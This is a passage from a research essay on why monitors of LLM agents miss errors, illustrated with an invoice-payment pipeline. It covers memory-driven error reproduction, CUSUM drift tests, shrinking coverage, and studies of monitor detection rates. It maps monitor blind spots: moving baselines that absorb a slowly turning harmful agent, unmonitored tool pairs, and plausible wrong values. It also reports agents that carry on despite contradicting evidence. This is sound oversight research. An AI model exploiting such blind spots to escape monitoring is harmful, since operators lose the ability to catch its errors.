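The model so far assumes that old errors don't create new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how they can. An agent retrieves a wrong record, acts on it, and stores the result for later runs to use. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer loop they call error reproduction. An agent acts on a faulty rule in its memory and later draws lessons from the record of what it did, which may lead it to infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove those records or any other rules the agent has derived from them.

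In the invoice pipeline, someone might correct the misread account number in memory but not in the payment history. An agent that later rebuilds the supplier's details from past payments would put the wrong number back.

If each stored error produces g new undetected errors a day, the model becomes

U(t+1) = (1 − r + g)U(t) + λ(1 − d).

With the same 5% repair rate and one new miss a day, the number of errors levels off at 50 instead of 20 if g is 0.03. If g is 0.05, reproduction cancels out repair and the number rises by one a day without limit. If g is 0.06, the number grows by 1% a day on top of the daily miss, reaching about 170 after 100 days and 3,700 after a year. Small changes in g matter a great deal when g is close to r, so a company would want to know which of the two is larger. Wang and colleagues report associations consistent with error reproduction, but they don't claim that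 errors must multiply, and g could be well below r in most systems.

### Slow drift

A large loss can also build up when a guardian sees every error but judges each one separately. Suppose a supplier charges $1 too much per pump on every order of 40 pumps, so each payment is $40 too high. The guardian has the correct amount but raises an alarm only when a payment is off by more than $100, because small differences from rounding and delivery are common. After 50 payments, the company has overpaid by $2,000 and the guardian has raised no alarm. Each overpayment is 0.4 times the alarm limit, and the total is 20 times the limit.

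The standard remedy is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. At each step the test updates a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is the observed value, μ is the reference value x should have, and k is an allowance for harmless differences. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a run of unusually low payments can't hide a later overcharge.

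With an allowance of $10 and a threshold of $500 (0.1 and 5 in the same units), each payment adds $30 to the score. The score reaches $480 after 16 payments and $510 after 17, which sets off the alarm. By then the company has overpaid by $680, about a third of what it would have lost over 50 payments.

This case has no noise. Suppose instead that correct payments vary around the expected amount with a standard deviation of $100. By a standard approximation, the same test would raise a false alarm about once every 60 payments and take about 15 payments on average to detect the overcharge. A larger allowance reduces the false alarms. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms for a two-sided test with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. But the allowance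 is then $50, more than the overcharge, and the test would need about 60 payments to detect it.

Choosing these settings is harder for language models than for payments because it is less clear what to measure, and CUSUM can add up small deviations only if they appear in the chosen measure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to detect scheduled drift in dialogues. The researchers developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule based on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of them, respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

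A CUSUM alarm also needs a reference value that the error hasn't affected. If the guardian takes the expected amount from a price list that already includes the extra dollar, the difference between the actual and expected amounts (x − μ) is zero for every payment, and the score never rises. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms with a baseline fitted only on healthy runs. This is the right principle, but someone has to know which runs were healthy, and a run with a fault that left no sign would probably be counted as healthy.

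### How coverage decays

All these calculations hold the guardian's position fixed. In practice its coverage can get worse without any change to the guardian itself.

One cause of gaps in coverage is growth in the number of tools an agent can use. McCann points out that different teams usually maintain an agent's capabilities and the checks on them, on different schedules. Suppose a company begins with 20 tools, all observed by the guardian. Each month it adds two tools but connects only one to the guardian. After a year it has 44 tools, and the guardian observes 32, or 73%. If this continues, coverage will approach 50%, the share of new tools that it connects, whatever the coverage was at the start.

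The guardian's coverage is lower for pairs of tools than for single tools. In McCann's browser example, the leak needed two tools, one to read the data and another to send it out. The company's 20 original tools formed 190 pairs, and the guardian saw both tools in every pair. Its 44 tools now form 946 pairs, and the guardian sees both tools in 496 of them, or 52%. Most of those pairs will never matter, and the figures don't account for how often agents use each tool, but each new tool adds more pairs than the one before.

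If errors are spread evenly over the tools, 27% of them now occur out of the guardian's view, close to the 30% in the earlier example. The guardian's own statistics wouldn't show this, because it could still catch 90% of the errors it can see, the same rate as a year earlier.

The other cause is a baseline that includes errors. Guardians often judge what is normal from recent records because conditions change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists several things that can shift after a system goes into use, including its users, the documents it retrieves and the model itself. When an alarm signals such a change, Xie recommends that the operator stop relying on the old calibration and rebuild it. But if the records used for rebuilding already contain errors, the new calibration will treat those errors as normal.

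Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, examined this problem in simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents legitimately learned new facts. A monitor that recalculated its baseline from the last 200 steps avoided most of those alarms but largely missed an agent that turned harmful gradually over 800 steps. Helm and colleagues also prove that once the window fills with records from after a sudden and lasting shift, a monitor with a moving baseline no longer raises alarms more often than it would have without the shift.

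Adding up the deviations doesn't solve this. Suppose the guardian runs the noise-free CUSUM test from before, but uses the average of the last 10 payments as its reference value. The first overcharged payment looks $40 too high. The second looks only $36 too high, because the first is now part of the average, and by the eleventh the difference is zero. The score peaks at $128, far short of the $500 threshold, and then falls. The window would have to cover at least 44 payments for the alarm to go off.

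A gradual overcharge is even harder to catch. If each payment is $1 higher than the last, the average of the previous 10 is at most $5.50 below the current payment. That is within the $10 allowance, so the score stays at zero. After 100 payments the company has overpaid by $5,050. The same test would have raised an alarm at the 42nd payment if it had compared each payment with the original correct amount.

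Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and detect every slow adversary. For some quantities, a company can avoid this dilemma by taking the reference from outside the records the guardian watches. For example, a price in a signed contract changes when the parties agree to change it, not when an agent starts paying more. But few aspects of an agent's behaviour can be checked against a contract.

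### When errors wash out

Missed errors don't always accumulate. If a run leaves nothing behind that later runs use, its errors don't carry over. If the company reloads its supplier details every night from a register that the agents can't edit, a misread account number lasts at most a day. In the model, r is then close to 1, and the number of errors stays close to the number missed that day.

Some systems partly correct themselves. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models moved away from a user's goal during conversations. They described the change at each turn as a + bD, where D is the current distance. This is the equation for stored errors in another form, with a as the inflow and −b as the repair rate. When b is negative, the distance levels off at −a/b. It did level off in their experiments, and reminders of the goal lowered the level.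 The conversations lasted only around ten turns, too short to show what happens over months.

How an agent stores its memories also affects how long an error lasts. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into conversations with two small models whose memory was a summary that the system rewrote after every exchange. The statement's effect on the models' replies shrank by about a fifth per turn on average. When the system instead kept each exchange as a separate entry, the false entry stayed in memory. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that small mistakes made during repeated rewriting can compound. Rewriting can therefore raise both the repair rate and the inflow of new errors.

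Errors can also cancel out if they are as likely to be too high as too low. If each of 50 payments is wrong by $40 in a random direction, the total is typically off by about $280, compared with $2,000 when every error is an overcharge. The company's accounts would look nearly right, but about half of the payments would still be too small, and those suppliers would be owed money.

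## Experiments that vary what the monitor is given

The calculations above assumed how many errors a guardian catches. Researchers can measure this by inserting known errors into a fixed set of runs and changing only what the monitor receives. This separates the effect of the monitor's position from its errors of judgement.

### Four views of the same clinical runs

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this for agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals in electronic health records. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight language models then judged each run separately.

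The main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half of this figure, so a discrimination score of 0.8 corresponds to 90%. These are the averages when Ghafouri asked the judges to examine each step.

| What the judge read | Discrimination, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
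| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The −0.01 matches the theory, which requires a value of about zero when the views are identical. In the case with the 0.00, the error did change the answer, but a judge that can't see the patient's record can hardly tell a wrong potassium level from a right one. The judges also flagged more than half of the correct runs in this position, so their detection rate alone would have made them look moderately useful.

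Giving the monitor the record system's replies helped most with misreported laboratory values, raising discrimination by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18 for the same errors, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value sound justified. Misreported values remained the hardest errors to catch even when the monitor saw the full run. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing a run. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run, which is a clear judgement error.

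Different methods missed different errors. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check, because the order was correct. A rule-based checker caught all 38 but none of the 60 wrong clinical codes, whereas a majority vote of the judges caught every wrong code. The checker caught 71% of all errors, the vote caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Combining the six judges helped much less, raising discrimination from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

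The 97% comes without a fair estimate of false alarms, because Ghafouri used the checker to select the correct runs, so it couldn't flag any of them.

### The wrong patient

In their review of clinical AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn that an early mistake about a patient's identity can affect every later step while the final answer still looks correct. They cite a study by Klang and colleagues, which first appeared as the preprint *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*. In it, six models made 1.2 million tool calls in a test environment built from real emergency department data. The models had to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into a patient's record, and could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure.

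Each batch contained ten records from one patient. In the tampered batches, one of the ten had another patient's header, a record number with one digit changed, or a different age. GPT-4.1 answered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of the runs with a swapped header and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the rest. GPT-5-chat never detected a mismatch, although it left out some responses.

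Nobody had appointed these agents to check the work they were doing, so their scores don't measure how well a guardian would do. In Ghafouri's experiment, the judges flagged 98% of wrong-patient actions when they were given the full run and told to look for errors. According to the review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, the agents in the study coded the visits accurately but wrote the codes into the wrong patients' records. A guardian that read only the copied codes would therefore be much less able to catch these errors. The misread digit in the supplier's account number is the same kind of error.

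### Leaks with a known ceiling

Ghafouri's experiment shows that some views are better than others, but for most views it doesn't show how close the judges came to the best possible score. Xu designed a test in which that score is known in advance.

The test covers 40 kinds of personal data held by a service with many customers. A user asks for one item, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives a value. The monitor must decide whether that value belongs to the user or leaked from another customer. For each kind of data, Xu prepared four equally plausible values. A program draws two of them and assigns one to the user with equal probability, so the value in the reply contains no clue and TV is 0. Xu then replaces a chosen share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. That share equals TV, so Xu can set the ceiling anywhere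 from 50% to 100%. A program scores the verdicts, without an AI judge.

When TV was 0, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the ceiling in that case. When every leak was a value of the wrong kind, their average rose only to 60.9% and the best model reached 70%, while the 20-line program scored 100%. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the ceiling, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a strong relationship. Several models gave nearly the same verdict every time.

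Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the item requested. Across the seven models tested on both versions, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. When TV was 0, the same instruction made no real difference (50.3% without it, 49.2% with it).

Better instructions are therefore an easy way to fix some judgement errors, but someone has to anticipate those errors first. Xu doesn't explain the 16 points that remained after the models were told what to look for, so a more capable model might still recover some of them.

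### A second run, real or imagined

When a leaked value looks normal, the monitor can repeat the request with the other customer's data changed, as in the calendar example. Xu tested whether monitors needed this second run, a rule for comparing the two runs, or both.

| What the monitor had besides the original run | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | Balanced accuracy with a comparison rule |
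| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| A second run that really took place | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value from the database | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined runs were useless because the models had no way to predict what the second reply would contain. Their predictions matched it 1.2% of the time, compared with an expected 25% for a random pick from the four values. Usually they repeated the value they had already seen, found no difference and approved the reply. When they predicted a different value, they mostly approved the reply despite the rule.

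Xu gave the models the option to answer that they could not verify the reply, in cases where this was the only correct answer. They chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the sound replies. Both were guessing, but a company that looked only at these verdicts would conclude that one guardian was lenient and the other strict.

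More replays help when chance can hide a leak. If the other customer's data has four possible values, it will be the same in two runs a quarter of the time, and a leak then won't make the replies differ. A monitor that compares two runs can therefore catch 75% of leaks and pass every sound reply, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The models scored 88.4% with two runs, slightly above the expected figure by luck, and 99.3% with four.

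Xu repeated the main comparison in other settings:

- **A real software flaw.** Xu reproduced a bug in the cache of a production AI server that could give one customer another's data. Monitors scored 51.0% with one trace and 92.6% with two traces and a rule.
- **Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user believes. The second run presented the same claim from a user with the opposite opinion. Monitors averaged 83.9% with both runs and a rule, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had done very well on leaks, was at 50%.
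- **Longer sessions.** Two of the seven models lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, while the other five held steady or improved.

One trace was not enough in any of these settings, but the benefit of a second varied a lot between models. A company would therefore have to test its own guardian on the kind of error it faces.

### How much of the reply to compare

Xu also tested how much of the two replies a monitor should compare. The test added a second place where a leak could appear, in a detail that the assistant mentions in passing. One group of monitors compared only the value the user had asked for, and the other treated any difference between the replies as a leak.

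| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught in the passing detail | Sound replies flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requested value only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole reply | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Neither group did well on leaks in the passing detail. Balanced accuracy on these leaks was about 50% for the narrow comparison and 57% for the broad one. The broad comparison caught most of them but also flagged most of the sound replies. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged 6% of sound replies and caught 40% of these leaks.

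The invoice guardian could compare a list of well-defined items, such as the account number, the amount and the purchase order number. Each item should be the same in two correct runs, so adding one to the list would cause few false alarms. But the guardian would still miss errors in any item not on the list.

### A benchmark that two AI judges had approved

In the first version of Xu's test, a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values, without knowing anything about leaks. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and in 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher one. A fair coin would give a split that lopsided about once in 37,000 tries. Two frontier language models had checked all 40 kinds of data and agreed that nobody could tell a user's own value from a leaked one.

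Random draws removed this clue and overturned three of Xu's findings. One model had scored 50% and seemed impossible to help, but it reached 79% in the corrected test. Monitors given the user's true value but no comparison rule scored 68.2% instead of 90%, because they had been relying partly on the size of the values. The third finding, that extra reasoning made monitors worse, was also reversed.

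When asked what a view does not contain, the two AI judges accepted plausible-looking examples as sufficient evidence. A vendor who uses a language model to confirm that a test set is fair could make the same mistake. Simple statistical checks on the inserted errors, like the one that exposed this flaw, take almost no effort.

### Monitors that compare runs

A monitor can also cover many ordinary runs at once. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tried this on an AI system that processes audit documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The researchers created document sets for 120 fictional companies. They ran the system on a clean set for each company and, for 100 of the companies, also on a copy with one inserted error, such as a wrong total, for 220 runs in all. Some monitors looked for unusual documents within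 a run, others compared runs, and one checked whether the system as a whole had processed every document it was supposed to.

The monitors couldn't tell the runs with inserted errors from the clean ones. The system had two serious defects: it treated every document as an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents never received any others to compare. One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run because the system was looking for invoice fields in documents that had none, so the number of findings didn't show which runs contained inserted errors.

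Boston and colleagues conclude that the system's defects masked the inserted errors. This is plausible, but the monitors also worked from measurements such as how completely the system extracted fields and how long each stage took, and a wrong total needn't change any of those. The monitors might have missed a wrong total in a well-built system too, and the experiment didn't include a repaired version for comparison.

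The study's evidence for wider monitoring is also weaker than it looks from the totals. The monitors produced 10,453 findings and rated 243 of them "critical". Of those, 220 came from the whole-system monitor, one for each run. According to a footnote, the cause was the simulator, which had counted hidden files created by macOS and so expected 20 documents instead of 10. The monitor correctly detected the mismatch, but its alarm couldn't show whether the system or the expected count was wrong. The other 23 critical findings came from a monitor that compared runs, and the researchers had chosen its "critical" rating in advance.

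### Run length and the agent's internal states

A monitor that tells failed runs from successful ones may be picking up something trivial. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer service agents that sometimes stop before completing a task, giving a polite final reply and no error message. They compared several monitors against rules that don't read the run's content.

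The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference between the run's text and that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.433 |
| The agent's internal states | 0.787 |

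Counting steps worked better than comparing the text or asking a language model, Mistral-24B, which classified 99% of runs as failures. But the relationship between step count and failure depended on the task. Failed runs were longer than successful ones for airline customers and slightly shorter for retail customers.

The internal states are the numbers that the agent's model computes just before each action. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far these numbers differed from their average across successful runs. This difference was the best signal, although its lead over the step count is small for a test with only 64 successful runs. Its score fell to 0.679 after they removed the effect of transcript length.

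The agent's model computes its internal states from the text it is given, so a perfect reader of all that text would learn nothing more from them. For a real guardian, they can make a sign of trouble easier to find, or contain traces of text that the guardian doesn't receive. They wouldn't reveal the wrong purchase order if the agent had no reason to doubt it. Reading them also requires access to the agent's model, which providers of commercial models generally don't give.

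Trivial rules are a bigger problem for diagnosis. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always blames the last step agreed with the official label 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where an agent gives up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could confirm in only 66 that a particular step had put the goal out of reach. A claim that a guardian finds the faulty step 90% of the time therefore means little without the last-step rule's score on the same runs.

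A guardian meant to prevent harm also has to judge a run before it ends. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict failure from the steps taken so far. With its threshold set to allow alarms on about 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Some simpler monitors caught as many or more, but their alarms tended to come just before the run ended. When the monitor predicted further ahead, it gave earlier warnings, but on some benchmarks it missed more failures.

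### Detection rates by type of failure

An average detection rate can hide large differences between types of error. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a study from August 2026, collected 2,823 runs. It reports detection rates by error type for nine collections of runs by live agents with real tools, though not every collection included every type. Its main monitor tracks numerical features of each step rather than reading the run as a language model would. These features are drawn from the wording of the output, the model's uncertainty, the tool used and any error messages, and the monitor raises an alarm when they depart from those of healthy runs.

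| Inserted failure | Share detected |
| --- | --- |
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The wrong purchase order belongs in the last row, because the agent carries on as usual. The same pattern appeared on an outside benchmark, where the monitor caught 51% of runs in which agents used more privileges than they should have, but only 4% of runs with inaccurate information.

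The study then added features that describe what the tools returned, such as whether a document was relevant to the search. Detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59% overall. It did not improve in the systems where the corruption left the text of the results unchanged. Wrong but plausible numbers also still went undetected, and the study concludes that catching them requires an outside reference.

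A language model usefully complemented this monitor. On the same collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 21 cases of a changed goal but only 18% of the corrupted content, all of which the monitor caught. Such figures may not hold for another system, though. A monitor calibrated on one model's runs scored an AUROC of 0.527 on another model's runs, close to guessing, and 0.885 after recalibration.

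### Constructed faults and older models

Researchers inserted most of the errors in these experiments, so the results don't show how often each type of error happens in practice. Ghafouri used up to 60 examples of each type. When the agents ran without inserted errors, the rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified its decision.

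Natural failures can also be harder for a monitor to catch than inserted ones. In the August study, 11 of 30 runs with no inserted faults failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught only one of the three invented counts. A five-line program that checks whether the run ended with a real answer caught all seven unfinished runs.

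Errors are usually much rarer in use than in a test, so a larger share of warnings will be false. If 1% of runs contained an error, Ghafouri estimates that only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. For Naagarajan and Streif's internal-state monitor, the figure is 6% at a setting that flags 10% of good runs. At that rate, someone at the invoice company would have to check about 16 flagged payments to find one bad one.

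Many of the other models, like those Xu tested, are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Ghafouri's judges included Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the August study relied mainly on small open models. A current model would probably notice more values of the wrong kind, and might not pass a run after pointing out that it contradicts the patient's record, but it would face the same limits on what it can catch.

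Guardians will also be checking the work of newer models. If those models make fewer obvious errors but still rely on whatever document a search returns, a larger share of their errors will be invisible to a guardian that reads only the summary, and the maximum share it can catch will fall.

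## Experiments on errors that spread and persist

The experiments that varied a monitor's view mostly tested whether the monitor noticed an error in a finished run. In a working pipeline, a missed error goes on to the next stage, where other agents may correct it, pass it on or build on it.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked errors through a chain of three agents. A planner gave a first answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it again after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed both and gave the final answer. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three benchmarks. The models made all the errors themselves, and none were inserted for the experiment.

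*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites Barrak's study as evidence that a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Barrak's data support the first claim, but the later agents seem to have corrected more errors than "a small fraction" suggests.

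The study's correction rates look small, from 1.3% to 10% depending on the model and its role. But they appear to be shares of all questions, including those the previous agent had already answered correctly. They match whole numbers of cases on only one benchmark, AGIEval, which uses questions from standardised exams. If the rates are shares of all AGIEval questions, the 2,104 runs went as follows.

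| Agent | Wrong answers received | Corrected | Newly introduced | Wrong answers passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | – | – | 377 | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The accuracies Barrak reports for the eight pipelines also imply 228 wrong final answers, so this reading is very probably right. Each later agent therefore corrected about 27% of the wrong answers it received.

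Barrak doesn't report a correlation between the first and final answers, but the same counts show how well one predicted the other. At most 30 of the 228 final errors followed a correct first answer, so at least 198 of them, or 87%, began with the planner. A wrong first answer led to a wrong final answer at least 52% of the time, compared with at most 1.7% for a correct first answer.

This doesn't prove that the planner's errors caused the later ones, because a question that is hard for the planner is usually hard for the executor and critic too. Separating the two explanations would require giving the executor a right and a wrong first answer to the same question in separate runs. The final error rate also depended heavily on which models served as the later agents. GPT-4o's first answers on AGIEval were wrong 40% of the time. The final answers were wrong 23% of the time when GPT-4o was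 also the executor and critic, but only 9% of the time when Claude was the executor and Gemini was the critic.

On LogiQA, a set of logic problems, the later agents helped much less. The number of wrong answers fell from 478 to about 430.

Every agent in this chain had the full question and could solve it from scratch. An agent paying an invoice with the wrong purchase order can't work out the right one without searching again, so 27% is probably too optimistic for errors of that kind.

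### Damaged messages

Barrak could study only the errors the models happened to make. Fault injection, in which researchers damage a working system on purpose, gives more control over the errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), for example, describes a tool that picks a set share of one agent's messages and corrupts a set share of the lines in each.

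In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested message faults in teams of agents working on 100 tasks, which included fixing software, running websites and doing office work. The researchers dropped messages, delayed them, altered their content, removed parts of them or replaced them with old ones. Of 15,882 runs with such a fault, 80% failed.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 21% were silent. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing, 26% when the content was wrong, and zero when the last handoff of evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. An agent usually stops or reports an error if it receives nothing, but it may carry on with an incomplete message.

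Some of these failures reflect a strict definition of success. In one silent failure, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, the verifying agent accepted it, and the team still gave the correct answer. The run counted as a failure because the answer lacked that evidence. This is a reasonable standard for a payment, but it means 80% isn't the share of runs with a wrong result.

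Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that arise in handoffs without any help from researchers. They examined 824 logs and sorted the errors into four types:

- corrupted intermediate results (37%)
- missing details (29%)
- ambiguous references, such as two names for one thing (27%)
- work that the receiving agent wasn't suited to do (7%)

The researchers then trained a small module that reads each message between agents and asks a short question if something seems unclear. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69%. The module resembles a guardian that observes every handoff, and the modest gain makes sense because it asks only when a message seems unclear. It would ask about a missing unit but not about a clearly written price taken from last year's purchase order.

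Faults can also slow a system down. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one step by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 48 or 59 seconds longer on average, depending on which step was delayed, although the medians were only 14 and 7 seconds. ChatDev's runs probably vary in length anyway, so some of the increase may be chance. The experiment didn't test whether the delays made the software worse.

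### How the arrangement of agents matters

Zhou and colleagues tested each fault in three arrangements. In a chain, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In a hierarchy, a supervisor delegates to the worker and checks the evidence itself. The "flat" arrangement is the chain with an extra route that sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

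With faults, the chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs, the hierarchy in 3.2% and the flat arrangement in 53.0%. Much of this gap comes from the choice of faults. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff after the worker had finished, which is where the extra route helps. When the fault occurred earlier, both routes carried the same damaged information, and the arrangements' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

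The extra route still did far more than a change of model. On a matched set of runs, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching between the three models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. (All three were fairly small or fast open-weight models, so a frontier model might do better.)

But the extra route mostly removed failures that people would have noticed anyway. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs in the chain and 16.6% in the flat arrangement. Because other failures became rarer, the silent share of all failures rose from 19% to 52%. In a smaller test, every flat run with a fault succeeded, yet in 97% of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence. A guardian that read only the final result would have had no reason to object, and the faulty evidence could have stayed in the records for a later run to use.

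The damage from an error also depends on how many agents read the faulty source. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into question-answering tasks for six arrangements of agents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in text that all the agents received, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared text.

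A supplier file that every agent consults is a shared source of this kind. If it contains the wrong account number, all the agents will agree on that number, and a guardian that looks for disagreement between them will miss the error.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that an error in a pipeline spreads to later stages, whereas a shared workspace can limit its spread if entries record their source and status. At the invoice company, a wrong price would travel roughly as follows.

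| Arrangement | Where the wrong price goes | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Every later stage | A later agent with another source for the price |
| Coordinator with workers | The coordinator, then any worker it briefs | The coordinator, if two workers report different prices |
| Hierarchy | Up through managers' summaries, which may leave out the source | The manager nearest the original work |
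| Shared workspace | Any agent that reads the entry, even months later | Any reader, if the entry shows where the price came from |

A coordinator is well placed to compare workers' results, but it can also send all of them in the wrong direction. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 59 failed runs of a system in which a manager assembles a team of experts. In 10 of those runs, the manager gave the team a garbled task or a different task. The experts' messages could then look sensible to a guardian that hadn't seen the user's original request.

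The agent whose work looks worst isn't always the source of the problem. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it from the team's messages. Picking the agent whose output had changed most identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. A method that first subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from earlier agents identified it 77% of the time, but this method needs a comparison run without the fault, which a company usually won't have.

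### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues also asked whether agents could have noticed their errors. They had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and trace each failure to its origin. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on.

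The agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem soon came back in another form.

These figures make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because the study included only failed runs. A run in which an agent fixed its error was more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. Agents also fixed some errors in the failed runs. In 11 of those runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than the error Wang and colleagues identified. In most of the 11, the blamed step was a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different error caused the failure. The only human check on the language model's labels was a comparison with those reviewers, who chose the same step or a neighbouring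 one 59% of the time.

A capable guardian that read the whole record might have caught many of the errors in the 68 runs. In the other 27, nothing in the record contradicted the error, so the guardian would have needed its own knowledge or an outside source to catch it.

In 25 of 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A guardian reading the messages between agents would not have seen that answer. The human reviewers had blamed one of the other agents in 21 of these 25 runs.

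### A blocked payment and an uncorrected memory

An error that ends with its run can do only limited damage. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that update their own memory, tools or procedures as they work. They point out that blocking a harmful response stops one event but doesn't show that its cause is fixed, because the stored item that led to the response may still be active.

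The misread account number from the invoice pipeline is an error of this kind. Suppose every invoice shows the correct number, but the summary normally leaves it out.

| Run | What happens | Guardian's verdict | Number in memory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent misreads a digit, saves the number and prepares a payment to the wrong account | Approved | Wrong |
| 2 | The agent retrieves the saved number and happens to include it in the summary, where it doesn't match the invoice | Blocked | Wrong |
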